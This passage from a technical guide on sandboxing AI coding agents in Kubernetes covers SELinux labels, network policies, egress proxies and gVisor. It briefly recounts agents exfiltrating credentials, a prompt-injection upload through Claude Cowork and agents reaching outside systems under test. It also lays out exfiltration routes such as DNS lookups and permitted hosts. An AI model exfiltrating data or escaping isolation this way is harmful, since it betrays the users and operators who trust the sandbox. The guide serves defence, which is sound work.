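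Running as a non-root user or in a user namespace protects against the first two flaws. For CVE-2025-52881, Sarai instead recommends rootless containers, where runc itself runs without root's powers on the node. Setting `hostUsers: false` in a pod doesn't achieve this, because it changes the users inside the container but leaves runc running as root. The full fix is to update to runc 1.2.8, 1.3.3 or a later version. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-52881 runc* (2025) lists the first fix for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 on 7 November, two days after the public announcement, but the first for OpenShift 4.17 on 22 January 2026. Teams on other runtimes also have reason to check, since Sarai believed that crun and youki had similar flaws.

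### When the host kernel is corrupted

Like the pod settings, SELinux fails if an attacker controls the host kernel. The policy, the labels of running processes and the code that checks those labels against the policy are all in the kernel's memory, so an attacker who can change that memory can give the agent's process a less restricted label or turn enforcement off.

SELinux can still block an earlier step of the attack, as it did in Red Hat's test of the networking flaw. For CVE-2026-31431, the cryptographic flaw from the same spring, Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-002 Cryptographic Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026) recommends enforcing mode as one way to limit local access, but treats the kernel update as the fix.

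### Nodes without SELinux, and AppArmor

SELinux can be enforcing, permissive or disabled. In enforcing mode, the kernel blocks what the policy forbids, while in permissive mode it only logs the violation. Red Hat Enterprise Linux, Fedora and CentOS turn SELinux on by default, but the container runtime must also have SELinux support enabled. In containerd, the runtime on many Kubernetes nodes, the `enable_selinux` setting is off unless the distribution or an administrator turns it on.

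Kubernetes doesn't report an error when a node lacks SELinux. A team could set SELinux labels in its agents' pod specifications, later add nodes whose operating system lacks SELinux, and lose the protection for every agent scheduled on those nodes. If a setup depends on SELinux, the agents' pods need a node selector that keeps them on nodes where SELinux is in enforcing mode.

Ubuntu and Debian use AppArmor by default. AppArmor attaches a profile to a program, listing the operations and file paths the program may use, whereas SELinux's rules refer to labels on files. Container runtimes have a default AppArmor profile that blocks, for example, writes to sensitive parts of `/proc`. They generally apply it to every container, so AppArmor has no counterpart to SELinux's categories. If agent A escapes from its container on such a node, AppArmor may still restrict it, but the default profile does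 not distinguish agent B's files from agent A's.

AppArmor does have one advantage in Kubernetes, which is that a pod can insist on it:

```yaml
securityContext:
  appArmorProfile:
    type: RuntimeDefault
```

According to Kubernetes' *Configure a Security Context for a Pod or Container*, if a pod explicitly requests the default AppArmor profile, a node where AppArmor is off refuses the pod. Without the explicit request, the profile still applies where AppArmor is available, but elsewhere the pod starts with no profile and no warning. The request is worth adding on clusters that use AppArmor, although it would keep the pod from starting on an SELinux node. A team can write a stricter profile and select it with `type: Localhost`, but must load that profile on every node where the pod might run.

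### One label for a whole namespace

If a pod's specification doesn't contain a label, the container runtime normally picks a unique one. This works best for short-lived agents because nobody has to keep track of labels. OpenShift instead gives each namespace a level when the namespace is created, and its default rules apply that level to every pod there. An older version of the OKD documentation calls this the namespace's default MCS label. A March 2026 log from RDO, a community project that packages the OpenStack cloud software, still shows a namespace with a single level, `s0:c28,c22`.

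By default, OpenShift gives all pods in a namespace the same SELinux categories and the same user ID, so neither SELinux nor file ownership separates agents that run in the same namespace. An agent that escaped to the node could read the workspaces of other agents in its namespace, but SELinux would still block its access to the node's own files and to other namespaces.

The simplest remedy is a separate namespace for each agent, or at least for each group of agents that are allowed to see one another's code. Setting a different level for each pod doesn't work under the default rules, which require the namespace's level. An administrator can relax that rule in a custom SCC. The `privileged` SCC allows any MCS label, according to OKD, but it also allows nearly everything else.

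On other Kubernetes distributions, anyone who can create pods can give a new pod the same categories as an existing agent, because the Pod Security Standards restrict the SELinux user, role and type but not the level. A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy can forbid this, for example by refusing pods in the `agents` namespace that set their own level.

### Volumes that several containers share

Categories cause problems when containers need to share files. GNOME, which develops a Linux desktop, had this problem on the machines that build and test its software. These machines use GitLab runners, which start containers for each job through Podman, a container engine, rather than through Kubernetes. Like the coding agent, the runners download a repository and run whatever its scripts contain.

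Each job uses two containers. A helper downloads the repository into a shared directory, and a build container runs the job's commands there. Podman gives each container its own random categories, so the build container can't open the files the helper wrote. Andrea Veri, who works on the runners, reproduced the problem with a test script, which Red Hat published in May 2026. The helper had the categories `c20,c540` and the build container had `c46,c331`, and the build container got "Permission denied" when it tried to read the file.

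GitLab's documentation suggests giving all of a runner's containers the same fixed level. The jobs then work, but concurrent jobs can read one another's source code and build results. GNOME uses a slightly better version, with one level for ordinary builds and another for Flatpak packages, so that only jobs of the same kind share files. Some machines run up to four such jobs at once. *SELinux MCS challenges with GitLab Runners* (dragonsreach.it, 2026), Veri's original account, calls this sharing acceptable because GNOME's own maintainers share the runners, and describes a plan to replace the setup with a disposable virtual machine for each job. A company whose agents work for competing customers could not accept this compromise.

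Kubernetes normally avoids GNOME's problem because the containers in one pod normally have the same level. The problem returns when two pods share a volume. Suppose agents A and B use one persistent volume as a package cache, and the runtime labels volumes in the traditional way. When agent A starts, the runtime changes the label of every file in the cache to A's categories. When agent B starts, the runtime changes the labels to B's categories, and agent A can no longer read the cache. Giving both agents the same level lets them share the cache but also opens their private workspaces to each other. It is safer to give each agent its own copy, or to provide the packages through an internal server.

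### The change in Kubernetes 1.36 and 1.37

Relabelling every file is also slow. A large repository with its installed packages can contain hundreds of thousands of files, and the pod can't start until the runtime has relabelled them all. On a nearly full volume, relabelling can fail because the labels need a little space.

Kubernetes now has a faster method, which attaches one label to the whole volume as it mounts it:

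```
mount -o context="system_u:object_r:container_file_t:s0:c100,c200" ...
```

The kernel then treats every file on the volume as if it had that label, without changing anything on disk, so the mount takes the same time however many files there are. The new method is also somewhat safer. An older Kubernetes flaw could make part of the node's disk appear as a pod's volume. With the traditional method, the runtime would relabel those files and give the pod access, whereas with the new one the files would keep their labels and SELinux would block the pod.

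Since version 1.28, Kubernetes has used labelled mounts for volumes that only a single pod can use. According to Kubernetes' *SELinux Volume Label Changes goes GA (and likely implications in v1.37)*, version 1.36 always used labelled mounts for these volumes and could extend them to other volumes, but the extension was off by default. Version 1.37, released in August, turned it on by default (Kubernetes, 2026). Administrators can still turn it off for a whole cluster, but only until version 1.38.

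A pod gets a labelled mount only if all of these are true:

- The node runs SELinux.
- The pod uses a persistent volume claim, the usual way to request lasting storage.
- The pod, or every container in it, sets `seLinuxOptions.level`.
- The storage driver declares support with `seLinuxMount: true`, or the volume is one of the few older built-in types that support it.
- The pod hasn't opted out.

Otherwise, the runtime relabels the files as before. The coding agent's specification isn't affected because its workspace is an `emptyDir` volume, but an agent that keeps its workspace on a persistent volume between sessions could be affected. On OpenShift, this can happen even if the author doesn't set a level, because OpenShift fills one in.

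The drawback is that a mounted volume can have only one label at a time. If two pods on the same node use the volume with different labels, the second stays in the `ContainerCreating` state until the first is gone. The Kubernetes project has seen real applications in which a privileged pod and an ordinary pod share a volume. For example, a privileged backup pod might read an agent's workspace while the agent is running. Under the old method, both could run. More rarely, two pods with different labels use separate directories of one volume.

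A pod can return to the old method with this setting:

```yaml
spec:
  securityContext:
    seLinuxChangePolicy: Recursive
```

The field belongs under `securityContext`, although the 1.37 release announcement leaves that out. All the pods that share the volume need the setting, because a pod that uses `Recursive` still conflicts with one that uses a labelled mount, and one of them gets stuck. The opt-out makes sense for the backup pod and the agent. For two ordinary agents with different categories, it only brings back the old problem, in which the first agent loses access to the files when the second one starts.

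Kubernetes recommends turning on the optional `selinux-warning-controller` before upgrading to 1.37. It uses events and the metric `selinux_warning_controller_selinux_volume_conflict` to report pods that share a volume under different SELinux labels. It also reports pairs that currently run on different nodes, because the scheduler could put them on the same node next time.

### Labels on a virtual machine

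Kata Containers runs each pod in its own small virtual machine, so the agent's system calls go to a guest kernel. On the host, the pod appears only as the virtual machine monitor, usually QEMU, and often a helper called virtiofsd that gives the virtual machine access to host files. An attacker who exploits a flaw in either program gains control of an ordinary process on the node, which SELinux can confine.

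QEMU and virtiofsd run under the SELinux type `container_kvm_t`. QEMU needs network tunnel devices and has to create files in the host's `/run` directory, and virtiofsd has to mount file systems. Walsh created a separate type with only the access these two programs need, because adding the permissions to `container_t` would have given them to every ordinary container. The runtime still gives each virtual machine its own categories.

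If agent A breaks out of its virtual machine through a flaw in QEMU, its code runs on the node as `container_kvm_t` with A's categories. The policy still protects the host's files, and the categories still protect agent B's, so the attacker needs another flaw, such as one in the host kernel, to go further. Without the label, the attacker would have all the access of QEMU's user account, which may be root.

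Veri's test included virtual machines and confirmed that the categories apply to them. One virtual machine ran with `c823,c999` and another with `c309,c405`. The second couldn't read the first one's file because the host refused the request from the second machine's virtiofsd. SELinux wasn't available inside the guests, so it didn't restrict what programs within one virtual machine could do to each other. Red Hat hoped the type would also work for Firecracker, another virtual machine monitor, and perhaps for gVisor, so teams that use either should check which label the process has.

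### Showing the labels and the denials

These commands run as root on the node:

```
getenforce                       # should print Enforcing
ps -eZ | grep -E 'container_t|container_kvm_t|spc_t'
ls -dZ /var/lib/kubelet/pods/*/volumes/*/*
ausearch -m AVC -ts today
```

The second command lists container processes with their labels. Two agents that must not share files should have different category pairs, and only known system pods should appear as `spc_t`. For a Kata pod, the QEMU process should have the label `container_kvm_t`. The third command lists the labels on the pods' volumes, where a writable volume with plain `s0` should be investigated. Inside an ordinary container, `cat /proc/self/attr/current` prints the agent's own label, but in Veri's virtual machines it printed only `kernel`, so labels for those machines have to be checked on the node.

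Two more commands use the Kubernetes API. The first shows the level that OpenShift gave the namespace, and the second shows which storage drivers support labelled mounts:

```
kubectl get namespace agents \
  -o jsonpath='{.metadata.annotations.openshift\.io/sa\.scc\.mcs}'
kubectl get csidrivers \
  -o custom-columns=NAME:.metadata.name,SELINUX:.spec.seLinuxMount
```

The `ausearch` command searches the audit log for denials. If agent A tried to read a file from the customer's project, the entry would look roughly like this:

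```
avc: denied { read } for pid=4127 comm="cat" name="orders.py"
  scontext=system_u:system_r:container_t:s0:c100,c200
  tcontext=system_u:object_r:container_file_t:s0:c100,c300
  tclass=file permissive=0
```

`scontext` is the label of the process and `tcontext` is the label of the file. Here the types are compatible but the categories aren't, which suggests that the file belongs to another container. A type such as `user_home_t` in `tcontext` would mean that the agent had tried to reach the node's own files, which should be inaccessible from inside its container. `permissive=0` means that the kernel blocked the attempt, while `permissive=1` would mean that it only recorded it.

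A volume with the wrong label produces the same kind of denial entry as an attack. Administrators sometimes respond by switching the node to permissive mode, which removes SELinux protection from every pod on it. Correcting the label usually fixes the problem. If an agent needs access that `container_t` lacks, Red Hat recommends Udica, a tool that generates a separate type for a single container.

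## Network policies and the agent's outgoing connections

SELinux categories keep two agents from reading each other's files, but either agent can still connect to the other or upload its own files to any server on the internet. Kubernetes limits connections with a NetworkPolicy, an object that lists which connections a group of pods may open or accept.

### How Kubernetes decides about a connection

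A NetworkPolicy selects pods by their labels and covers incoming connections (ingress), outgoing connections (egress) or both. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, a pod that no policy selects may connect to anything and accept connections from anywhere. Once a policy selects the pod for egress, the pod may open only the connections that at least one policy allows. The same rule applies separately to ingress. Replies to a permitted connection always get through.

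Network policies only add permissions, so no policy can forbid what another allows. If three policies select the coding agent's pod, the agent may open any connection that at least one of them allows. Anyone who can create policies in the `agents` namespace can therefore remove all the namespace's network limits with a single policy that allows all connections.

A connection between two pods needs permission at both ends. If the agent's egress policy allows connections to the billing database but the database's ingress policy allows only the billing program, the agent's connection fails. If no ingress policy selects the database, only the agent's egress policy can block the connection.

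The API server stores network policies but doesn't enforce them. The cluster's network plugin, which connects the pods to one another, must enforce them, and not every plugin can. Without a suitable plugin, the API server still accepts a policy and `kubectl get networkpolicy` still lists it, but the policy blocks no connections.

Even a suitable plugin takes some time to apply a new policy, and the Kubernetes API doesn't show when it has finished. A pod that starts before then runs without protection, so the policies should be created before the first agent pod. Once a policy is applied, the plugin has to isolate each new pod it covers before the pod's first container starts. The rules that allow traffic may take effect slightly later, which can make the agent's first download fail. Plugins also differ in whether a stricter policy cuts connections that are already open, but replacing the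 agent's pod avoids that uncertainty.

### A policy for the coding agent

The first step is a policy that selects every pod in the namespace and lists no connections:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: default-deny
  namespace: agents
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes:
  - Ingress
  - Egress
```

Without the `policyTypes` lines, a policy that has no egress rules covers only ingress, and the agent can still connect anywhere.

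This policy would have stopped Claude Code from sending out the cloud credentials in Anthropic's February 2026 internal exercise. Anthropic concluded that only the environment can protect against this, by blocking the upload regardless of intent and by keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach.

The default-deny policy also blocks DNS, the service that translates names into addresses, so the agent can't find the servers it needs. A second policy allows it to contact the cluster's DNS server:

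```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: allow-dns
  namespace: agents
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes:
  - Egress
  egress:
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: kube-system
      podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          k8s-app: kube-dns
    ports:
    - protocol: UDP
      port: 53
    - protocol: TCP
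      port: 53
```

`namespaceSelector` and `podSelector` are a single entry here, so together they select the DNS pods in `kube-system`. With a dash before `podSelector`, they would be two entries, and the agent could reach every pod in `kube-system` on port 53. `kubectl describe networkpolicy` shows how Kubernetes parsed the file. The labels and port depend on the distribution. On OpenShift, for example, the DNS pods are in the `openshift-dns` namespace and listen on port 5353.

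The last policy allows the model API, the Git host and a package mirror, which the company runs in the same cluster so that its agents don't need the public registry:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: coding-agent-egress
  namespace: agents
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      app: coding-agent
  policyTypes:
  - Egress
  egress:
  - to:
    - ipBlock:
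        cidr: 203.0.113.20/32      # model API
    - ipBlock:
        cidr: 198.51.100.0/24      # Git host
    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 443
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: packages
      podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          app: mirror
    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 8080
```

The agent's pod needs the label `app: coding-agent`, or this policy won't select it. If the `packages` namespace limits incoming connections, it also needs a policy that allows connections from the agents. Nothing needs to connect to the agent, so this policy has no ingress rule.

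### What addresses and ports can't express

A NetworkPolicy can allow the model API and the Git host only by IP address, not by domain name. Large services change their addresses often, and when the model API's address changes, the agent stops working until somebody edits the policy. Many services also share addresses with unrelated sites through a content delivery network, so allowing one site can also allow thousands of others.

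A NetworkPolicy also can't distinguish between users of the same service. For example, the company's repository and an attacker's may be on the same Git host, with the same address and port. The requests differ in their path and token, which are encrypted in transit.

DNS gives the agent another way to send data out. The agent can look up a name that consists of the data followed by a domain that the attacker owns. The cluster's DNS server has no record of that name, so it forwards the query to the attacker's DNS server. The agent's pod never connects to anything outside the cluster, so the policy doesn't block the transfer. A DNS name can have up to 253 characters, so an API key fits into one lookup, while a large repository would take many thousands of lookups.

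NetworkPolicy covers TCP, UDP and SCTP. The network plugin determines whether a default-deny policy also blocks other protocols, such as ICMP, which `ping` uses.

### Metadata, the API server and the node

On the large public clouds, a virtual machine can request credentials for its own cloud account from a metadata service at the address 169.254.169.254. If an agent can reach that service, it may be able to act as the node. The policies above don't list the address, so they block it. The danger comes when somebody tires of updating address ranges and allows every address on the internet. Such a rule needs exceptions for the metadata service and the company's own network:

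```yaml
  - to:
    - ipBlock:
        cidr: 0.0.0.0/0
        except:
        - 169.254.169.254/32
        - 10.0.0.0/8
```

These exceptions apply only within this rule. Another policy that allows `0.0.0.0/0` without them makes the metadata service reachable again.

The policies also leave out the Kubernetes API server. If an agent does need it, it is hard to determine which address the policy should allow. Pods contact the API server through a service address, which the node replaces with the server's real address. Kubernetes doesn't define whether the plugin applies the policy before or after that replacement, so a rule that works with one plugin may fail with another. Podala Narasimha gives the agent no route to the API server and has separate tool servers hold the credentials and make the requests. Microsoft's *Network security best practices for Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS)* notes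 that network policies don't replace access controls on the API server, so the tool servers' permissions still need limits.

Standard network policies can't block traffic between a pod and the node it runs on. Kubernetes always allows this traffic, which lets the kubelet run its health checks. The agent can therefore contact any program that listens on the node's address, such as a monitoring tool without a password. In a one-node test cluster, this includes the API server. A firewall on the node can block the agent's access to these programs. Some network plugins are stricter than the standard, so only a test can show whether a particular cluster allows these connections.

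Pods with `hostNetwork: true` share the node's address. Most plugins can't distinguish these pods' traffic from the node's own and ignore the pods when matching policies to pods. An agent in such a pod would therefore have no effective egress policy. The Baseline and Restricted levels keep these pods out of the agents' namespace, but system pods in other namespaces often use the host network, and the agent can reach any that run on its own node.

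### Policies that use names

Some network plugins accept rules based on names. Cilium, one of the most widely used, runs a DNS proxy on each node. When the agent looks up `git.example.com`, the proxy forwards the lookup, reads the addresses in the answer and permits the agent to connect to them. If the Git host moves, the next lookup updates the list. A Cilium policy for the coding agent could look like this:

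```yaml
apiVersion: cilium.io/v2
kind: CiliumNetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: coding-agent-names
  namespace: agents
spec:
  endpointSelector:
    matchLabels:
      app: coding-agent
  egress:
  - toEndpoints:
    - matchLabels:
        k8s:io.kubernetes.pod.namespace: kube-system
        k8s-app: kube-dns
    toPorts:
    - ports:
      - port: "53"
        protocol: ANY
      rules:
        dns:
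        - matchName: model-api.example.com
        - matchName: git.example.com
        - matchName: mirror.packages.svc.cluster.local
  - toFQDNs:
    - matchName: model-api.example.com
    - matchName: git.example.com
    toPorts:
    - ports:
      - port: "443"
        protocol: TCP
  - toEndpoints:
    - matchLabels:
        k8s:io.kubernetes.pod.namespace: packages
        app: mirror
    toPorts:
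    - ports:
      - port: "8080"
        protocol: TCP
```

The `dns` rules limit which names the agent can look up, so it can no longer send data to an attacker's DNS server. The example in Podala Narasimha's framework allows lookups of any name, so it doesn't prevent this. The policy with the `dns` rules has to replace `allow-dns` and `coding-agent-egress`. If `allow-dns` stayed in place, it would still allow every lookup.

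Cilium still allows or blocks each connection by IP address. If the Git host shares an address with other sites, the agent can look up the Git host and then request a different site from the server at that address.

Managed Kubernetes services differ in how they support filtering outgoing connections by domain name. According to Podala Narasimha, Google's GKE has a `FQDNNetworkPolicy` object that requires Dataplane V2 and handles at most 50 addresses per name. Microsoft's AKS offers name filtering as a paid add-on, and Microsoft warns that it may slow down above roughly 1,000 requests per second per pod. He reports that the standard plugin on Amazon's EKS has no name-based rules, so teams there need Cilium or a proxy, though AWS's current documentation is worth checking before designing around that limitation.

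A company that uses its cloud provider's own models may not need domain-name rules for them. All three clouds offer private connections that give the model API an address inside the company's network, and an ordinary NetworkPolicy can allow that address.

### Policies that a namespace owner can't undo

A NetworkPolicy belongs to one namespace, and whoever manages that namespace can loosen it. The Kubernetes project is developing ClusterNetworkPolicy for rules that apply across the cluster. ClusterNetworkPolicy merges two earlier objects, AdminNetworkPolicy and BaselineAdminNetworkPolicy, into one with two tiers (Network Policy API, *API update for v1alpha2*, 2025).

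The plugin checks the Admin tier first. Within it, policies with a lower priority number come first, each policy's rules run from top to bottom, and the first match decides. `Accept` allows the connection and `Deny` blocks it, and in both cases the plugin ignores all later rules. `Pass` leaves the decision to the namespace's own policies. The following policy keeps agents away from the billing namespace and the metadata service, whatever anyone adds in `agents`:

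```yaml
apiVersion: policy.networking.k8s.io/v1alpha2
kind: ClusterNetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: agents-forbidden
spec:
  tier: Admin
  priority: 10
  subject:
    namespaces:
      matchLabels:
        kubernetes.io/metadata.name: agents
  egress:
  - name: no-billing
    action: Deny
    to:
    - namespaces:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: billing
  - name: no-metadata
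    action: Deny
    to:
    - networks:
      - 169.254.169.254/32
```

The Baseline tier holds defaults for pods that no NetworkPolicy selects. A Baseline rule can't reopen a connection for a pod that already has a default-deny policy, because Network Policy API treats anything that the namespace's policy doesn't allow as blocked. Google Cloud's *Configure cluster network policies* could suggest otherwise, since it describes unmatched traffic as moving on from the namespace's policies to the Baseline tier.

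An `Accept` rule in the Admin tier can weaken an agent's protection. One of Google Cloud's examples accepts DNS traffic from every pod in the cluster. Because an `Accept` ends the evaluation, this rule could override a stricter DNS rule for the agents. Administrators should exclude the `agents` namespace from such a rule.

ClusterNetworkPolicy is still an alpha feature. Seetharaman (2026), in *[ANNOUNCE] Network Policy API v0.2.0 released*, announced its first release in June and a target of reaching beta around the KubeCon conference in November. Until a resource reaches beta, the project may change it incompatibly or remove it, according to Network Policy API's *Versioning*. Calico and Kube-OVN already supported it in June, and Cilium followed on 30 July, according to Vibert and Chaiehloudj (2026), in *Cilium 1.20*. Mitchell (2026), in *Google adds cluster-wide network policy to GKE preview*,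 reports that Google added it to GKE as a preview in August. The limits aren't settled either, since Google allows 100 rules per direction in one policy, while the June release cut the maximum from 100 to 25.

Red Hat's *Chapter 3. AdminNetworkPolicy [policy.networking.k8s.io/v1alpha1]* still covers the older object for OpenShift 4.22. Cilium has had a cluster-wide policy for longer, but Google Cloud doesn't recommend it for new deployments on GKE. A company that can't accept an alpha feature can instead use RBAC to let only the platform team edit NetworkPolicies.

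### An allowed domain allows everything behind it

Rules based on domain names would not have stopped the upload from Claude Cowork, because it went to Anthropic's own domain, which Cowork needs to reach. The malicious file contained the attacker's API key, so Anthropic's Files API stored the documents in the attacker's account.

Anthropic used to think of its list of approved domains as a filter on destinations and now describes it as a "capability grant". Letting the coding agent reach its Git host carries the same risk, because an injected instruction can include a token for the attacker's account, which the agent can use to push the source code to a repository there.

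To fix the problem, Anthropic put another proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine. It intercepts requests to Anthropic's API and passes only those that carry the machine's own session token, so it rejects requests that use a key from a file. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic couldn't do this check on its servers, where requests from Cowork look like those from any other customer.

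Anthropic also found that its standard components, such as gVisor and the hypervisor, were dependable, while the proxy it wrote itself was the part that failed. A company that builds its own egress proxy should expect to spend much of its security review on that proxy.

### Egress proxies and OpenShell

An egress proxy makes connections on the agent's behalf and can block any of them. Kubernetes network policies can make the proxy the only destination the agent may contact, but they can't redirect traffic to it, so an environment variable is set to direct the agent's programs to the proxy. A program that doesn't use the variable can't connect to anything.

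The proxy should run in its own pod. A NetworkPolicy applies to every container in a pod, so giving internet access to a proxy in the agent's pod would also give it to the agent.

The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to check more than the host name. It presents its own certificate for the Git host, which the agent accepts because the pod is configured to trust the proxy's certificate authority. The proxy then checks the request and forwards it over a second encrypted connection. The proxy is a valuable target because it handles the source code and tokens unencrypted.

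NVIDIA OpenShell is an open-source sandbox for agents that is built around such a proxy. By default it refuses every connection. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* explains that the destination and the program that opens the connection must both match the same block of the policy. A block for the coding agent's Git host could look roughly like this:

```yaml
network_policies:
  git_host:
    name: git-host
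    endpoints:
    - host: git.example.com
      port: 443
      protocol: rest
      enforcement: enforce
      rules:
      - allow: {method: GET, path: "/company/shop.git/**"}
      - allow: {method: POST, path: "/company/shop.git/**"}
    binaries:
    - {path: /usr/bin/git}
```

Git puts the repository's name in the path of each request, so a rule can let the agent use the `shop` repository but not one in an attacker's account. Git also has separate paths for downloads and pushes, so a rule can allow only downloads. For the model API, a rule could permit only the path that accepts messages. That would have blocked the Cowork upload, because the Files API has a different path.

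Two defaults can leave this protection off. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, an endpoint without a `protocol` line accepts any method and path. With `protocol: rest` but no `enforcement` line, the proxy runs in `audit` mode, which logs violations but still forwards the requests. NVIDIA recommends starting in `audit` mode to check the rules and then switching to `enforce`.

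OpenShell identifies a program by its path and a hash of its contents, which it records when the program first runs. If injected code replaces `git` with another program, the hash no longer matches and the proxy refuses the connection. The hash check doesn't stop injected code from running the real `git`, so protection against that depends mostly on the path rules.

The proxy also checks which address a permitted name resolves to. An attacker who controls a permitted name could change its DNS record to point at an internal address, an attack called DNS rebinding. OpenShell blocks private addresses unless the policy names the internal host or lists the address range, and it always blocks the link-local range that contains the metadata service.

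The proxy can also keep the real credentials away from the agent. The agent holds only a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real key when a request goes to an approved host, port and path. An attacker who steals the placeholder gains nothing. But a path rule alone doesn't block a request that uses the attacker's own key on a permitted path, so Anthropic's fix checks the token itself.

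When an agent tries to connect to a destination that isn't in the policy, OpenShell can ask a person to approve the connection. An approval lasts as long as the sandbox does. Since people tend to approve most requests, a fixed list of allowed destinations is better for agents that run unattended.

How well OpenShell resists tampering depends on its version. In July 2026, NVIDIA's *Kubernetes Sandbox Topology* described running the supervisor, which enforces the policy, inside the agent's container. The supervisor needed capabilities such as `SYS_ADMIN` and `NET_ADMIN`, which Baseline does not allow. The proxy blocked an upload in Red Hat's test, but Red Hat warned that the supervisor and proxy shared a kernel with the agent, so an attack on that kernel could disable them. In NVIDIA's newer best-practices guide, the agent's side runs without root or capabilities and sends its connection requests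 to the supervisor over an authenticated channel. On Kubernetes, a NetworkPolicy blocks all other traffic, which again requires a network plugin that enforces the policy.

| Control | What it checks | Where it runs | What an agent would need to tamper with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetworkPolicy | Addresses, ports, pod labels | Network plugin on the node | Permission to edit policies in its namespace, or control of the node |
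| Name-based policy | The same, plus DNS names | Network plugin and its DNS proxy on the node | The same |
| ClusterNetworkPolicy, Admin tier | Addresses, ports, pod and namespace labels | Network plugin on the node | Permission to edit cluster-wide policies, or control of the node |
| Proxy in a separate pod | Host, method, path and, with suitable rules, credentials | Its own pod | A flaw in the proxy, or control of the proxy's node |
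| Proxy in the agent's container | The same as in a separate pod | The agent's container | A flaw in the separation inside the container, or in the kernel |

A proxy can't judge the content of a permitted request. The agent has to send source code to the model API and write to the Git host. If the `shop` repository is public, an injected instruction can make the agent post a secret in a comment there, and the request will pass every check on host, path and token.

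### Connection tests

AI developers' own reports from 2026 describe agents under test that reached outside systems where network isolation was misconfigured. Reading the policy files isn't enough to catch such a mistake. The tests have to run inside the agent's pod, under the same labels and on the same kind of node. These connections must succeed:

```
getent hosts git.example.com
git ls-remote https://git.example.com/company/shop.git
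curl -m 5 -sS -o /dev/null https://model-api.example.com
curl -m 5 -sS -o /dev/null http://mirror.packages.svc.cluster.local:8080
```

An error such as "401 Unauthorized" from the model API counts as a success here, because it shows that the request arrived. The following connections must fail:

```
curl -m 5 https://www.example.org              # a site that isn't listed
curl -m 5 https://1.1.1.1                      # an outside address, no DNS
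curl -m 5 http://169.254.169.254               # cloud metadata
curl -m 5 -k https://$KUBERNETES_SERVICE_HOST  # Kubernetes API server
nc -z -w 5 10.244.3.17 5432                    # the billing database's pod
getent hosts www.example.org                   # needs name-based DNS rules
```

With only the ordinary NetworkPolicies, the last lookup succeeds, which shows that the DNS route is still open. A proxy setup needs three more tests that must fail: a direct connection with `curl --noproxy '*'`, a request for a repository outside the permitted path, and, if the proxy checks credentials, a request to the model API with a valid key from another account.

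A connection can fail because the destination is down or the address is wrong, so the same commands should also run in a pod that no policy selects, where the connections should work. Another useful test is to connect to port 10250 on the agent's own node, where the kubelet listens. The standard rules allow that connection, and if it succeeds, the node's firewall and the kubelet's own access checks have to protect the port.

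NetworkPolicy has no logging of its own, but some plugins do. On GKE, Google Cloud can log every connection that a policy allows or denies. Cilium has an audit mode that lets traffic through and records what a policy would have blocked, and since version 1.20 its Hubble tool names the policy responsible:

```
hubble observe --type policy-verdict --verdict AUDIT --print-policy-names
```

Audit mode doesn't block any connections, so after turning on enforcement, and after every change to the network plugin, operators have to rerun the tests that check that forbidden connections fail.

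## gVisor and microVMs, which put another kernel under the agent

Pod settings, SELinux labels and network policies can fail if an attacker takes control of the host kernel, which handles every system call from an ordinary container. Two open-source projects, gVisor and Kata Containers, put a second kernel between the agent and the node. gVisor is a kernel that runs as an ordinary program. Kata gives each pod its own virtual machine and guest kernel. A microVM is a virtual machine with only a few devices, so it starts fast and uses little memory.

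### Opening a file in three set-ups

Suppose the coding agent keeps its workspace on a persistent volume mounted on the node, and a test opens the file `orders.py` there. The test makes the same system call, `openat`, in every set-up, but different code handles it. This matters because an attacker can try to exploit a flaw in any of that code.

In an ordinary container, the host kernel handles the whole call to open a file. The seccomp filter allows the call because almost every program needs to open files. The kernel then follows the path through the container's mounts, checks the file's owner and label, and calls the driver for the volume's file system. It returns a file descriptor, a number that the test uses to read the file. An attacker can reach all of this code, and one exploitable flaw in it can be enough to take over the node.

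In gVisor, a component called the Sentry takes the place of the kernel. By default, gVisor uses seccomp to intercept the call before the host kernel carries it out, then passes it to the Sentry. The gVisor project describes the Sentry as a new implementation of Linux's system calls in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors. The Sentry can handle many calls without the host. For example, if the test requests its process number, the Sentry looks it up in its own table.

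The Sentry does need the host to open `orders.py`. A second process, the Gofer, has access to the container's files and gives the Sentry a file descriptor for each mounted directory when the container starts. The Sentry looks up the path, checks the permissions and makes its own `openat` call to the host kernel, starting from the workspace's descriptor, so the test never directly chooses the arguments of that call.

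This shortcut, called directfs, made gVisor faster and somewhat less strict. Previously, the Sentry sent every file operation to the Gofer, and its seccomp filter kept it from opening files itself. When gVisor (2023) made directfs the default, it loosened the filter to allow those calls and gave the Sentry privileges that override file ownership. The Sentry still can't follow symbolic links on the host, open the host's `/proc` or move outside the directories it received. In gVisor's benchmarks of realistic programs, directfs cut the running time by 12%. A team that prefers the stricter filter can set `--directfs=false`, as gVisor's *Filesystem* explains, but a coding agent that opens thousands of small files would run noticeably slower.

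When the agent creates or changes files in the container's root filesystem, the Sentry keeps them in a separate layer on top of the image. gVisor's *Rootfs Overlay* (2023) notes that using this layer requires neither the Gofer nor calls to the host. By default, gVisor stores the layer's contents in a file in the container's directory on the node, so Kubernetes can still count them towards the pod's storage limit.

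An attacker in the gVisor pod therefore has to exploit the Sentry first. This gives the attacker control of a process that has few privileges and can make only a limited set of host system calls. The process can't start programs on the node or, in the usual configuration, open new host sockets. To take over the node, the attacker normally needs a second flaw, in the part of the host kernel those calls reach. The two kernels share no code, so one bug is unlikely to work against both.

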